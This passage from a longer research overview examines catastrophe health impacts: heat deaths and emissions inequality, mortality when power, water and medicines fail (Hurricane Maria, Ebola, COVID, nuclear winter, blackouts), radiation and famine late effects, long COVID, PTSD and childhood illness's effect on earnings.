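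A billion deaths would require famine, war or social collapse on a scale that the mortality models don't include. This is a good reason not to treat 83 million as an upper limit, but it doesn't make a billion the central estimate, especially for warming of only 2°C.

### Who would die, and who produced the emissions

Many poor countries are already hot, so further warming brings them more dangerously hot days and prevents few deaths from cold. They also have less money for cooling and medical care. IIR's *Chilling prospects 2026 identifies countries at high risk for rising heat-related mortality* (2026) reports that 12 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa are at high risk of a steep increase in heat deaths by 2050.

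Access to cooling is probably the largest difference between households in the same climate. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2018 that 8% of the 2.8 billion people in the hottest parts of the world had air conditioning, compared with more than 90% of households in the United States and Japan. A tin roof can make a home hotter than the air outside. A family that owns a fan may be unable to afford to run it all night, and fans help less in very hot, dry air because they blow heat onto the skin.

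Heat endangers outdoor workers even when they are young and healthy. Hard physical work can produce several times as much body heat as sitting still, so a farm labourer overheats at a temperature that someone resting in the shade could tolerate. Resting would help, but workers paid by the tonne or the day lose income when they stop. In Central America, many sugar-cane cutters have developed chronic kidney disease, and repeated work in the heat is probably an important cause.

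Older people account for most heat deaths almost everywhere. Their bodies cool less effectively, they are more likely to have heart disease, and those who live alone may have nobody to notice they are ill. For now this raises the toll in rich countries, which have older populations, and partly explains why Europe has so many heat deaths. Poor countries are protected by their younger populations, but they will lose this protection as the number of people over 65 in Africa and South Asia grows rapidly in the same decades that heat increases.

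The countries most at risk have mostly emitted little. Since the industrial revolution, the United States has produced about a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, and Africa about 3%. According to State of the Planet's account of Bressler's study, the lifetime emissions of 3.5 Americans, 15.6 Mexicans or 146.2 Nigerians cause one death, so one American contributes as much to the death toll as about 42 Nigerians.

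The countries that emit the least are not always the ones harmed most. Canada and Russia emit a lot but might have fewer temperature-related deaths as they warm. Qatar and Kuwait have some of the world's highest emissions per person and some of its most dangerous heat, but their citizens can mostly stay in air-conditioned buildings, while migrant workers from countries such as Nepal and Bangladesh do much of the outdoor work.

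People in future generations would also die from emissions they did not produce. Much of the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide lasts for centuries, but Bressler and Carleton's team counted deaths only up to 2100.

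## What happens to health when power, water, medicines and hospitals fail?

A catastrophe can kill people far from any explosion or flood by cutting off the services that keep them alive. People who depend on machines or regular drugs would die first. Dirty water, untreated illness and missed vaccinations would kill people later, and probably many more of them in poor countries. Researchers have measured such deaths after hurricanes and epidemics. Help could still arrive from elsewhere in those cases, so the results are an uncertain guide to a failure that affects many countries at once.

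### Who dies first

A person who cannot breathe without a ventilator dies within minutes once its battery runs out. Premature babies lose heat quickly and may survive only hours without a warm incubator and oxygen. Most people with kidney failure need dialysis, in which a machine filters their blood, about three times a week. Without it, fluid and potassium build up, and most patients die within a week or two. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. When they run out of injected insulin, acids build up in the blood and can kill them within days.

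These deaths may not begin at once. Many hospitals have enough generator fuel for a few days, and insulin keeps for about four weeks at room temperature. A two-day power cut therefore mainly threatens people who rely on electrical medical equipment, while a two-month cut threatens almost anyone with a serious chronic illness.

Power cuts also endanger healthy people, because water pumps and treatment plants need electricity. When taps run dry, people drink from rivers and shallow wells, and diarrhoeal diseases such as cholera spread. Young children are the most likely to die. In 1991, bombing destroyed most of Iraq's power supply, and many water and sewage plants stopped working. Alberto Ascherio and colleagues surveyed Iraqi households and estimated that about 46,900 more children than normal died between January and August. War injuries, an uprising and sanctions probably contributed to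 these deaths. The number is also uncertain because later surveys cast doubt on other Iraqi figures from that decade.

Missed vaccinations take the longest to cause deaths. A measles outbreak may not start until a year or more after clinics close, when enough children are unvaccinated for the virus to spread.

### Counting the deaths from Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico, an American territory of about 3.3 million people, on 20 September 2017. In early December the official death toll was 64. Puerto Rico's forensic institute had to confirm each death, and death certificates often didn't mention the hurricane when someone died of an existing illness.

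Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households. By the end of December, households had gone an average of 84 days without electricity and 68 days without water. Almost a third reported problems with medical care, most often because they could not get medicines or had no power for breathing equipment. Relatives attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted care.

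Two other teams used death records. Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, projected how many deaths to expect from trends since 2010. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, compared deaths with those in the same months a year earlier.

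| Estimate | Period | Excess deaths | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kishore and colleagues | September–December 2017 | 4,645 | 793–8,498 |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, ignoring migration | September 2017–February 2018 | 1,191 | 836–1,544 |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, allowing for migration | September 2017–February 2018 | 2,975 | 2,658–3,290 |
| Cowan and colleagues | September 2017–March 2018 | 1,650 | Not given |

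The survey's range is wide because its households reported only 38 deaths after the storm. They reported 18 in the nearly nine months before it, which implies a death rate of about 2.6 per 1,000 a year when the normal rate was around 8. *Detailed Discussion*, a critique of the survey, calls this almost statistically impossible. Kishore's team used official records for its baseline, so the 18 deaths did not enter the calculation directly. But the low count suggests that some people forgot earlier deaths or misdated them, and deaths wrongly dated to after the storm would make the estimate too high. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, which would make the estimate too low.

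Santos-Burgoa and colleagues' two figures differ because of migration. Many people left for the mainland after the storm, which lowered the number of deaths expected on the island and so raised the estimated excess. Cowan and colleagues' comparison is probably too low for the same reason. The best estimate is therefore 2,975, which Puerto Rico's government adopted as the official toll in 2018, although it excludes people who died after moving. The University of Toronto's *New study shows higher death toll among Puerto Ricans following Hurricane Maria* describes excess deaths among Puerto Ricans on the mainland, which were more evident among people with less education.

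The causes of death are consistent with a failure of medical care. Cowan and colleagues found that death rates rose by 43% for sepsis (an extreme reaction to infection), 23% for Alzheimer's disease, 17% for kidney failure and 15% for diabetes. Cancer deaths barely changed, perhaps because interrupted cancer treatment takes longer than six months to affect survival.

In the least developed municipalities, 43% more people died than expected, the highest excess of any group that Santos-Burgoa and colleagues reported. Cowan and colleagues found that high death rates after the storm were more likely in neighbourhoods with more old people, more apartment buildings and more households without a car. Remote areas waited longest for electricity, but Kishore's team found no clear link between remoteness and death rates. Their survey recorded only 38 deaths, so it could easily have missed a link.

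### Do storms keep killing for years?

Most studies of disasters stop counting deaths within a year. *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States* (Young and Hsiang, 2024) looked for deaths up to 20 years after a storm. It examined 501 storms from 1930 to 2015 and estimated how each state's monthly death rate changed after a storm, separating out the overlapping effects of earlier storms. Death rates stayed above normal for about 14 years. The average storm caused 7,000 to 11,000 additional deaths, compared with 24 in official records.

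Young and Hsiang at first suspected a calculation error. They accounted for temperature, seasons and long-term trends in each state, and the effect disappeared when they randomly shuffled the dates and places of the storms. These checks make a simple statistical mistake less likely, but they don't show how a storm could kill someone ten years later. Possible explanations, which the study did not test, are that families spend their savings on repairs instead of health care, younger relatives move away, or local governments cut health budgets.

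*Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* covered 179 storms from 1988 to 2019 but counted only deaths in the month of each storm and the month after. It found about 18,700 excess deaths, or about 100 per storm, in places where the researchers were at least 95% sure that deaths had risen, according to HealthDay's *Cyclone Excess Death Count Varies by Storm, Social Vulnerability*. Young and Hsiang's results imply a similar number for the first two months, roughly 75 to 120 per storm, but these early deaths are only about 1% of the total they estimated.

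The other 99% needs confirmation from other researchers. Young and Hsiang's results imply that storms account for a quarter of all infant deaths in the mainland United States, which is hard to accept without a known cause. Almost all of these infants died more than 21 months after the storm, so they had not been conceived when it struck.

At the same wind speed, the additional risk of death was about three times as high for Black Americans as for white Americans. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so the true difference could be much smaller. Storms were also 2.8 times as deadly in the states that had them least often. If that is because people there were less prepared, a catastrophe that nobody has experienced could be even deadlier.

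### When epidemics close clinics

The 2014–16 Ebola epidemic killed about 11,300 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Many clinics closed, and patients avoided those that stayed open for fear of infection. The virus also killed about 8% of Liberia's doctors, nurses and midwives.

Alyssa Parpia and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the loss of care during the West African Ebola epidemic caused about 10,600 additional deaths from malaria, HIV and tuberculosis in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, nearly as many as Ebola itself caused. More than half were in Guinea, where Ebola killed the fewest people. The researchers assumed that access to treatment fell by half in all three countries. Surveys suggested a fall of about that size, but it varied between places and diseases, so the total is approximate.

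Women in Sierra Leone used health services less during the Ebola epidemic. Laura Sochas and colleagues combined the size of this fall with estimates of how many lives those services normally save. Their lowest estimate was 3,600 additional deaths of mothers and newborns, including stillbirths, in about a year. Ebola itself killed almost 4,000 people in the country. The researchers did not count the additional deaths directly because death records were too incomplete.

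COVID-19 disrupted care in far more countries. In a 2020 WHO survey, about 90% of 105 countries reported disrupted health services. Timothy Roberton and colleagues projected that less care and food could cause between 250,000 and 1.2 million additional child deaths in low- and middle-income countries over six months. UN estimates of child deaths continued to fall in 2020, which suggests that the worst projections did not come true. However, many countries had no new data, so the UN had to extend earlier trends.

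The evidence is stronger for particular diseases. New tuberculosis diagnoses fell from 7.1 million in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2020. WHO later used models to estimate that disruption caused almost half a million extra tuberculosis deaths from 2020 to 2022, and about 63,000 extra malaria deaths in 2020 and 2021.

According to UNICEF, 67 million children missed some or all of their routine vaccinations between 2019 and 2021. Many would have missed them anyway, since about 19 million did in 2019. Measles deaths rose by 43% from 2021 to 2022, to about 136,000. Missed vaccinations contributed to that rise, as did the return to normal social contact after unusually low levels in 2021.

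### Medicines and water in a nuclear winter

New Zealand could probably grow more of its own food in a nuclear winter than most countries, but it would soon run short of medicines if trade stopped. Wilson, Wood and Boyd (2025), in *Capacity to manufacture key pharmaceuticals in New Zealand after a global catastrophe*, selected New Zealand's ten most prescribed medicines that can treat acute illness, including paracetamol, the antibiotic amoxicillin, aspirin and the asthma drug salbutamol. The researchers looked up a modern method of making each one and checked whether New Zealand produces the ingredients.

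New Zealand could make none of the ten medicines. All require chemicals from oil refining, which the country no longer does, and seven also require minerals it doesn't mine. Wilson and colleagues expect that more people would die of infections, heart disease, stroke and asthma once stocks ran out. Untreated infections would probably harm Māori, Pacific peoples and poorer New Zealanders most, because they already have higher rates of infectious disease.

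The study did not estimate how long stocks would last or how many people would die. Its list of medicines was based on number of prescriptions, so it includes an antihistamine but not insulin. People could also replace some imports by using older methods to make aspirin from willow, though much less efficiently, and to extract insulin from the pancreases of slaughtered animals, as New Zealand once did. Larger countries depend on trade too. The United States makes only about 12% of the active ingredients in its generic medicines.

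Cold could also cut off water. *Frost depth increase under a nuclear winter scenario* (Lamilla Cuellar, Palm and colleagues, 2025) combined a climate simulation of a US-Russia nuclear war with estimates of where cities' water pipes are. Deeper frost would put 5 to 9 million km of pipes in 92 countries at risk of freezing. These pipes may be the main source of water for more than 2 billion people.

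This estimate measures exposure rather than deaths. The researchers inferred the location of pipes from night-time lights and built-up land, and not every pipe at risk would burst. Their scenario is a severe nuclear winter, which requires a large amount of soot to reach the stratosphere. *Protection of subterranean water infrastructure in an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario* (Williams, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that piling soil over pipes reduced the number of people affected in a model by up to about 90%.

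Pipes in warm regions would be especially vulnerable to freezing because engineers bury them closer to the surface. In December 2022, several days of frost burst pipes and threatened dozens of water systems in the American Deep South, where freezes usually last only hours (Fortune, *The Deep South's infrastructure is cracking under the bomb cyclone*, 2022).

Researchers have not produced a single estimate of deaths from the combined loss of water, medicines and food. Vilhelmsson and Baum (2023) note in *Public health and nuclear winter* that outbreaks of cholera, dysentery and typhus are possible, but that public health organisations devote almost no resources to the subject.

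### Solar storms and attacks on the grid

The sun sometimes throws out huge clouds of magnetised gas. When one hits the Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field and drives electric currents through long power lines. These currents can make the grid unstable and overheat transformers. In March 1989, a solar storm cut off power to about 6 million people in Quebec for about nine hours. The strongest storm on record, in 1859, occurred before there were power grids. Estimates of the chance of a similar storm in any decade range from less than 2% to 12%.

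How long a blackout lasts would depend mainly on whether large transformers survive, because they can take more than a year to replace. In 2013 the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that a solar storm like the one in 1859 would leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for 16 days to two years. In 2012 the organisation that sets reliability standards for North American grids concluded that voltage would probably collapse before many transformers were damaged. In that case, operators could restore power within hours or days.

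Nuclear war could cause much longer blackouts. Explosions would destroy power stations and lines, and a weapon exploding high above the atmosphere would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage equipment across a continent. Even conventional attacks can disrupt several services at once. REACH's *Cold Spots Risk Assessment* describes how repeated attacks on Ukraine's energy system during freezing weather in the winter of 2025–26 interrupted electricity, heating and water.

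Cyberattacks on power grids have so far caused only short blackouts. In December 2015, attackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored power within hours by operating switches by hand. To cause a blackout lasting months, a cyberattack would probably have to destroy equipment that is hard to replace, not just switch it off. Cyberattacks on hospitals have probably killed more people than attacks on grids. Claire McGlave and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ransomware, which locks an organisation's computers until it pays, killed 42 to 67 American Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021.

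### Would a long blackout kill 90% of Americans?

The claim that a year without electricity would kill up to 90% of Americans comes from a novel. In July 2008 the congressman Roscoe Bartlett told a House committee about the manuscript of William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which an electromagnetic pulse kills 90% of the population within a year. Bartlett asked William Graham, who chaired a congressional commission on the threat, whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range."

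Graham used a rough comparison, not a model. A tenth of the population would be about 30 million people, which he thought was probably how many a basically rural economy could support. That is close to the US population in 1860. Later witnesses and campaigners presented the figure as the commission's own estimate.

The comparison is a weak basis for estimating a death toll. Modern Americans have better seeds and more medical knowledge than people had in 1860, but far fewer horses, wells and hand tools. Deaths among patients who depend on medical technology could not add up to 90% of the population either. About 550,000 Americans are on dialysis and about 2 million have type 1 diabetes, together less than 1% of the population. Most of the deaths would have to come from thirst, hunger, infection or violence.

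There might be enough food to prevent most deaths from hunger. Richards estimates that American stocks could last 21 to 22 months under strict rationing, which implies that the main problem would be moving food without working fuel pumps, refrigeration or payment systems. In large cities, clean water would be a more urgent problem than food.

Real blackouts have killed a far smaller share of people. In Puerto Rico, where households went without power for an average of 84 days, excess deaths were about 0.09% of the population. However, ships and aircraft brought food, fuel and generators from the mainland, which could not send as much help if the whole country lost power. In 2011 Thomas Petermann and colleagues studied a hypothetical two-week blackout across several German states. They expected medical care to collapse almost completely within a week, even with local emergency help, but did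 not estimate the number of deaths.

A year-long blackout across the United States could plausibly kill millions of people, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that 90% of the population would die. Even in a severe solar storm, Lloyd's estimates that far fewer people would lose power than in a nationwide blackout.

### Imports, chronic illness and poverty

Rich countries have more people who depend on complex medical care to survive, partly because that care has kept them alive. These countries can quickly lose this survival advantage when the care stops. Their homes may also be unsafe without electricity. Brian Stone and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a blackout lasting several days during a heatwave in Phoenix, Arizona, where nearly every home has air conditioning, could kill about 13,000 people and send around half of the residents to emergency departments. A policy brief from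 the Toda Peace Institute argues that digital technology would also make it harder for New Zealand to adapt after a distant nuclear war.

Within a country, richer households can cope for longer because they may have a generator, a larger supply of medicine and a car to reach a working hospital. Age and illness also limit who can leave. In Kishore and colleagues' survey, people who left home after Hurricane Maria and did not return had a median age of 25, compared with 50 for those who stayed or died.

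If the grid failed, little would change at first in a poor village without electricity, but the village may still depend on imported vaccines, malaria drugs and HIV treatment. Britta Jewell and colleagues estimated in 2020 that if half the HIV patients on treatment in sub-Saharan Africa lost their drugs for six months, about 296,000 more people would die within a year. Indian factories make most of these drugs, so a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could cause such an interruption.

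## What illness and disability remain years later?

Many survivors of a catastrophe become ill years or decades later. Radiation raises the risk of cancer for the rest of a person's life, and hunger before birth can raise the risk of schizophrenia and probably diabetes in adulthood. Infections and frightening experiences can cause lasting disability, and sick children tend to earn less as adults. These effects are harder to measure than deaths, partly because researchers can study only people who lived long enough to take part.

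### Cancer in atomic-bomb survivors

RERF's Life Span Study provides most of the evidence on the late effects of radiation. It has followed 120,321 people since 1950, including 26,580 who were in neither Hiroshima nor Nagasaki when the bombs fell. Japan's family registers record almost every death, so the researchers have lost track of very few participants.

To estimate each survivor's dose, researchers asked where the person was, what stood between them and the explosion, and whether they were sitting or standing. They combined the answers with measurements from the Nevada test site of how much radiation Japanese-style houses blocked. The estimates leave out fallout and radioactivity in soil and buildings, which RERF believes added little. Ohtaki, Otani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effects of non-initial radiation exposure on solid cancer mortality risk* that these sources added much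 more in Hiroshima. If so, some people whom RERF counts as barely exposed received a substantial dose, which could distort its estimates of risk.

Leukaemia appeared about two years after the atomic bombings and was most common after six to eight years, according to *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025). Solid cancers, such as those of the lung, breast and stomach, began to increase after about ten years. *Solid Cancer Incidence among the Life Span Study of Atomic Bomb Survivors* (Grant, Brenner and colleagues, 2017) reports 22,538 solid cancers among 105,444 participants between 1958 and 2009, and estimates that radiation caused 992 of them.

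| Dose (Gy) | People | Solid cancers | Due to radiation | Share due to radiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.005 | 61,217 | 12,592 | Fewer than 5 | Under 0.1% |
| 0.005–0.1 | 27,511 | 5,674 | 88 | 2% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 5,594 | 1,217 | 86 | 7% |
| 0.2–0.5 | 5,926 | 1,414 | 204 | 14% |
| 0.5–1 | 3,136 | 889 | 250 | 28% |
| 1–2 | 1,565 | 560 | 240 | 43% |
| Over 2 | 495 | 192 | 121 | 63% |

Smoking caused more than three times as many cancers in the group as radiation did, mainly because most participants received very little radiation. Yet doses of 0.2 to 0.5 Gy, too low to cause radiation sickness, caused about 34 cancers per 1,000 people. At that rate, a million survivors with similar doses would have about 34,000 additional cancers. The lifetime figure would be higher, since the count began 13 years after the bombings and many people exposed as children were still alive when it ended. But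 a dose that builds up over weeks, as it can with fallout, may cause fewer cancers than the same dose received all at once.

Women had 726 of the 992 cancers, partly because 59% of the participants were women. For people exposed to 1 Gy at the age of 30, the rate of solid cancer at 70 was 64% higher than normal in women and 20% higher in men. The number of additional cases differed much less, at about 55 a year per 10,000 women and 43 per 10,000 men, because men's normal cancer rate was higher. Children were the most vulnerable, and the percentage increase in risk was about a fifth smaller for every ten years older a person was at exposure.

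### The survivors' children

Radiation harmed some children before they were born. Those exposed between the 8th and 25th weeks of pregnancy were more likely to have an intellectual disability and did worse at school, but researchers found no such effect from exposure earlier or later in pregnancy. Exposed children also grew up shorter and seem to have a higher risk of cancer. But the study has only about 3,600 participants, and Kamiya and colleagues warn that poor food and sanitation after the bombings may have contributed.

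There is no clear evidence that survivors passed on radiation damage to children they conceived later. RERF has followed nearly 77,000 people born after the bombings, some to survivors and others to unexposed parents, and has found no increase in birth defects, cancer, diabetes, heart disease or early death among survivors' children. Their average age was 63 in 2020, so differences could still appear as they reach the ages when these diseases are most common.

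Studies of disease could also miss inherited mutations, most of which occur in parts of the DNA that do not code for proteins. *Evidence for a transgenerational mutational signature from ionizing radiation exposure in humans* makes this point and reports evidence of a pattern of mutations linked to parents' exposure. Earlier genome research had found no significant increase in mutation rates. RERF plans to sequence the genomes of survivors, their partners and their children, which should help settle whether the children have more mutations, though these would not necessarily make anyone ill.

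### Communities near weapons tests

Governments have exploded more than 2,000 nuclear weapons in tests. *Let us be guided by past harms to prevent future ones* (McGinty, 2026), a statement from an anti-nuclear doctors' organisation, notes that the fallout fell disproportionately on colonies, Indigenous peoples and ethnic minorities. The test sites included the Marshall Islands, French Polynesia, Algeria, Aboriginal land in Australia and Western Shoshone land in Nevada. The inequality was mainly in exposure, because governments chose sites far from their own large cities, among people who had little power to object.

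The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands from 1946 to 1958. *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands* (Makhijani, 2025) reports that even on atolls officials classed as having low exposure, the average thyroid dose was 0.27 Gy, 60% more than among people evacuated from Pripyat, the town beside the Chernobyl reactor. US government scientists have estimated at different times that the tests would cause 170 to 500 additional cancers. The lower estimate is only 1.6% of the cancers the islanders would have had anyway, but in the same projection, radiation accounts for more than half of all cancers among people who were on Rongelap and a neighbouring atoll during the fallout from the 1954 Bravo test.

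French Polynesia had a much smaller projected increase. *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* estimated that French tests would cause 29 additional thyroid cancers (range 8 to 97), 27 of them in women, compared with 1,524 cases expected without the tests.

The health effects are most disputed around Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out more than 450 nuclear explosions between 1949 and 1989. In *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality in Populations Living Around the Semipalatinsk Nuclear*, Dyussupov, Kissina and colleagues (2026) compared villages near the site with a district that received little fallout. Age-standardised cancer death rates were about six times as high in the exposed villages from 1965 to 1974 and still twice as high after 2020.

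Radiation probably explains only part of that difference. Cancer death rates were already five times as high between 1949 and 1954, although the first test took place in August 1949 and solid cancers usually take ten years or more to appear. The typical dose in the exposed group, about 0.86 Gy, would raise the rate of solid cancer by only roughly 40% if the risk were the same as in Japan. Differences in diagnosis, record-keeping, diet or smoking could account for much of the rest.

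The estimated doses may be too high. In *Studies of Health Effects from Nuclear Testing near the Semipalatinsk Nuclear Test*, Grosche, Zhunussova and colleagues (2015) report that older methods tended to overestimate exposure around Semipalatinsk. A newer method gave an average of 0.09 Gy and a maximum of 0.63 Gy in a larger group of residents. Kazakhs probably bore more of the burden than Russians. People of Asian origin made up 82% of those who died of cancer in the exposed villages, compared with 64% in the other district, but the two populations therefore differed in more than their exposure.

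### Skin cancer after a nuclear war

Soot in the stratosphere heats the air and destroys ozone, which blocks most of the ultraviolet light that burns skin, but the soot also shades the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used climate simulations to estimate how these opposing effects would change deaths from skin cancer.

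After a war between India and Pakistan that produced 5 Tg of soot, ozone loss would increase the ultraviolet light that burns skin by 20% to 55% at its peak, depending on the simulation. This would cause 5,300 to 9,800 additional deaths in the first 10 to 15 years and 21,000 to 75,000 over a century. The total over a century is higher because skin damaged in the early years can become cancerous much later.

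After a US-Russia war that produced 150 Tg of soot, ultraviolet light at the surface would fall by about 90% within six months. By the eighth or ninth year it would rise to 40% above normal, because the soot would clear before the ozone recovered. Over a century there would be about 15,800 fewer skin-cancer deaths than without a war. This estimate assumes that nobody dies in the war or the famine. When Xu and colleagues allowed for famine deaths, nearly all of the reduction disappeared, because far fewer people would be alive to benefit from it.

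Even 75,000 deaths over a century would be about as many as skin cancer caused worldwide in 2000 alone. Xu and colleagues assumed that people would spend as much time outdoors as before and take no extra precautions. The toll could be lower if people used hats and shade, or higher if medical care were poor.

Russia, the United States and China would have the most additional deaths, so the burden would not fall mainly on the poorest countries. African countries would have few, because dark skin gives much more protection and ultraviolet light would increase less near the equator. The figure for China is probably too high, because the model infers skin colour from local sunlight and so assigns many people in eastern Asia the same sensitivity to ultraviolet light as northern Europeans.

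### Hunger before birth

The Dutch Hunger Winter of 1944–45 allows researchers to study prenatal hunger almost as an experiment. A German blockade cut rations in the western Netherlands to well under 1,000 kcal a day for several months, until liberation in May 1945. Food was reasonably plentiful before and after, so researchers can tell from a person's date of birth which part of pregnancy coincided with the famine.

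Anita Ravelli and colleagues found in 1998 that people exposed to the famine before birth controlled their blood sugar less well at about 50, an early sign of diabetes. Ezra Susser and colleagues found in 1996 that people conceived at the height of the famine had about twice the usual risk of schizophrenia, though the study had few cases. But Zena Stein and colleagues found in 1972 that young men exposed before birth did as well as others in army intelligence tests. Their adult height also differed little. Robert Scholte and colleagues later found that people exposed early in pregnancy were less likely to have a job in their fifties.

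The Chinese famine of 1959–61 lasted much longer, so most children exposed in the womb were also hungry as infants. In 2005, David St Clair and colleagues studied part of Anhui, one of the worst-hit provinces. The risk of schizophrenia there was 0.84% for people born in 1959 and 2.15% for those born in 1960. The Dutch and Chinese results are similar despite very different health systems and diets, which makes it more likely that prenatal hunger is a cause. In China, Douglas Almond and colleagues also found more illiteracy and less employment among people exposed before birth.

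The evidence from China on diabetes is weaker. Many studies compared people born during the famine with people born afterwards, who were younger and so less likely to have diabetes. When Chihua Li and L. H. Lumey compared those born during the famine with people born both before and after it in 2017, most of the apparent effect disappeared. A study of Ukraine's famine of 1932–33 provides better evidence. Lumey and colleagues reported in 2024 that people exposed in the womb during early pregnancy in the worst-hit regions were more than twice as likely as unexposed people to develop type 2 diabetes.

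Famine studies can also miss harm because the weakest children are more likely to die. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 children are robust, with a 10% risk of some adult disease, and 200 are frail, with a 30% risk. Without a famine, 14% of the 1,000 develop the disease. A famine then kills 80 of the robust children and 100 of the frail ones, and raises the survivors' risks to 11% and 33%. Only 13.7% of the survivors develop the disease, so the famine appears slightly beneficial even though it harmed every child.

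Tue Gørgens and colleagues found that taller children were more likely to survive the famine in China, which partly hid the stunting it caused. The researchers estimated how tall survivors would otherwise have been from the heights of their children, who shared their genes but had not lived through the famine. They concluded in 2012 that the famine had made survivors exposed before the age of five 1 to 2 cm shorter.

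Births can be selective too. In Anhui the birth rate fell by about 70% between 1958 and 1960, and the women who still had children were probably healthier or better fed than average. The Life Span Study has a similar problem, because it leaves out everyone who died before 1950.

### Long COVID

Long COVID means symptoms, such as exhaustion, breathlessness and trouble concentrating, that continue or appear months after a coronavirus infection. Under WHO's 2021 definition, symptoms last at least two months, are usually present three months after infection and have no other explanation. The US National Academies' 2024 definition is broader and includes any of a long list of symptoms present for at least three months, without requiring a positive test.

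Estimates of how common long COVID is vary widely. The Global Burden of Disease researchers estimated in 2022 that 6.2% of people with symptomatic infections had at least one of three groups of symptoms three months later. In 2025 Yiren Hou and colleagues combined hundreds of studies and got 36%. Ziyad Al-Aly and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 400 million people had had long COVID by the end of 2023, including those who had recovered. In a US government survey in 2023, 8.4% of adults said they had ever had it and 3.6% said they still did.

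Definitions account for some of this variation. In 2025, Lauren Wisk and colleagues applied five published definitions to the same American patients, and the share with long COVID six months after infection ranged from 14% to 22%. Comparison groups matter at least as much, because tiredness and headaches are common in people who were never infected. In a 2022 Dutch study by Aranka Ballering and colleagues, 21.4% of infected people had new or much worse symptoms after three to five months, but so did 8.7% of similar people without a recorded infection, so the virus was probably responsible for the symptoms in about 12.7% of infected people. Studies without a comparison group, including many behind the 36% estimate, probably overestimate how common long COVID is.

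The risk of long COVID has also fallen. Among American veterans, Yan Xie and colleagues found that about 10% of unvaccinated people infected early in the pandemic had long COVID within a year, compared with 3.5% of vaccinated people infected with the later Omicron variant. They attributed most of the fall to vaccines. Unequal access to vaccines therefore probably left more disability in poorer countries, though few of them have measured it. In England, Sharmin Shabnam and colleagues found in 2023 that working-age people in the most deprived areas were 46% more likely to report long COVID than those in the least deprived.

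### Depression and post-traumatic stress

A substantial minority of people who live through a disaster develop a lasting mental illness. Fiona Charlson and colleagues estimated for WHO in 2019 that 22% of people in areas affected by conflict had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. About 9% of the population had a moderate or severe condition. The figures include people who would have been ill without the conflict. PTSD involves repeated, distressing memories of an event and efforts to avoid reminders of it.

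Distress often fades, but not always. Ronald Kessler and colleagues surveyed people who had lived in the path of Hurricane Katrina, which struck the American Gulf Coast in 2005. The share with probable PTSD rose from 15% about six months after the storm to 21% a year later, probably because many people still had damaged homes and no steady income. Ethan Raker and colleagues found that about one in six low-income mothers from New Orleans still had symptoms of PTSD 12 years after the storm. Money and housing may therefore help people recover as much as counselling does.

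A disaster can also affect the mental health of people who were never in physical danger. Damian Santomauro and colleagues estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic added 53 million cases of major depression worldwide in 2020, an increase of 28%. Women and younger people had the largest increases. Most of the underlying surveys came from richer countries, so the global total is uncertain.

### How childhood illness lowers later earnings

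Illness and hunger in early childhood can slow the growth of the brain and body. Sick children also miss lessons and leave school earlier. As adults they may be less productive, work fewer hours or be limited to low-paid jobs.

The best evidence comes from programmes that improved children's health. From 1969 to 1977, researchers gave a nutritious drink to children in two Guatemalan villages and a less nutritious one to children in two others. John Hoddinott and colleagues traced the children decades later and found that men who had received the more nutritious drink before the age of three earned 46% more an hour. Women's wages did not clearly rise. The estimate for men is imprecise because the study included only four villages.

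Evidence from pandemics is more disputed. Almond found in 2006 that Americans who were in the womb during the 1918 influenza pandemic were less likely to finish high school, and that the men earned less. Ryan Brown and Duncan Thomas replied that many young men were away at war, so babies conceived in those months had poorer and less educated fathers than usual. When they adjusted for this, little of the effect remained.

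Lower earnings can affect the next generation. In the United States, children inherit nearly half of the percentage difference between their parents' earnings and the average, according to estimates compiled by the economist Miles Corak. If childhood illness cut a father's earnings by 20%, his children would earn about 10% less and his grandchildren about 5% less. In Denmark, where the inherited share is about 15%, his children would earn about 3% less. These calculations probably overestimate the effect of illness, because parents and children also have similar earnings for reasons that illness would not change, such as where they live.

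Illness prolongs inequality in this way when poor children suffer more of it or their parents cannot afford treatment and extra schooling. The death of a parent can have a similar effect. Susan Hillis and colleagues estimated that 10.5 million children had lost a parent or another caregiver to COVID-19 by May 2022, with the highest rates in Africa and South-East Asia.

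## Do catastrophes always widen inequality?

Catastrophes often kill poor people at higher rates than rich people, but some have left incomes more equal among the survivors. The same catastrophe can widen inequality in one respect, whether deaths, survivors' incomes or recovery, and narrow it in another.

### Why richer people usually live longer

Fundamental-cause theory gives a general reason to expect unequal deaths. Link and Phelan (1995) developed it in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, partly to explain why the gap in health between richer and poorer Americans had persisted, and for heart disease had grown. In 1964 the sociologist Charles Kadushin had declared that lower-class Americans were no longer more likely to become ill, because sanitation, vaccination and rising living standards had removed most of the old causes. But smoking then became more common among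 poorer Americans as news of its dangers spread, because richer people were more likely to quit. Before the 1960s there had been no evidence that poorer Americans smoked more.

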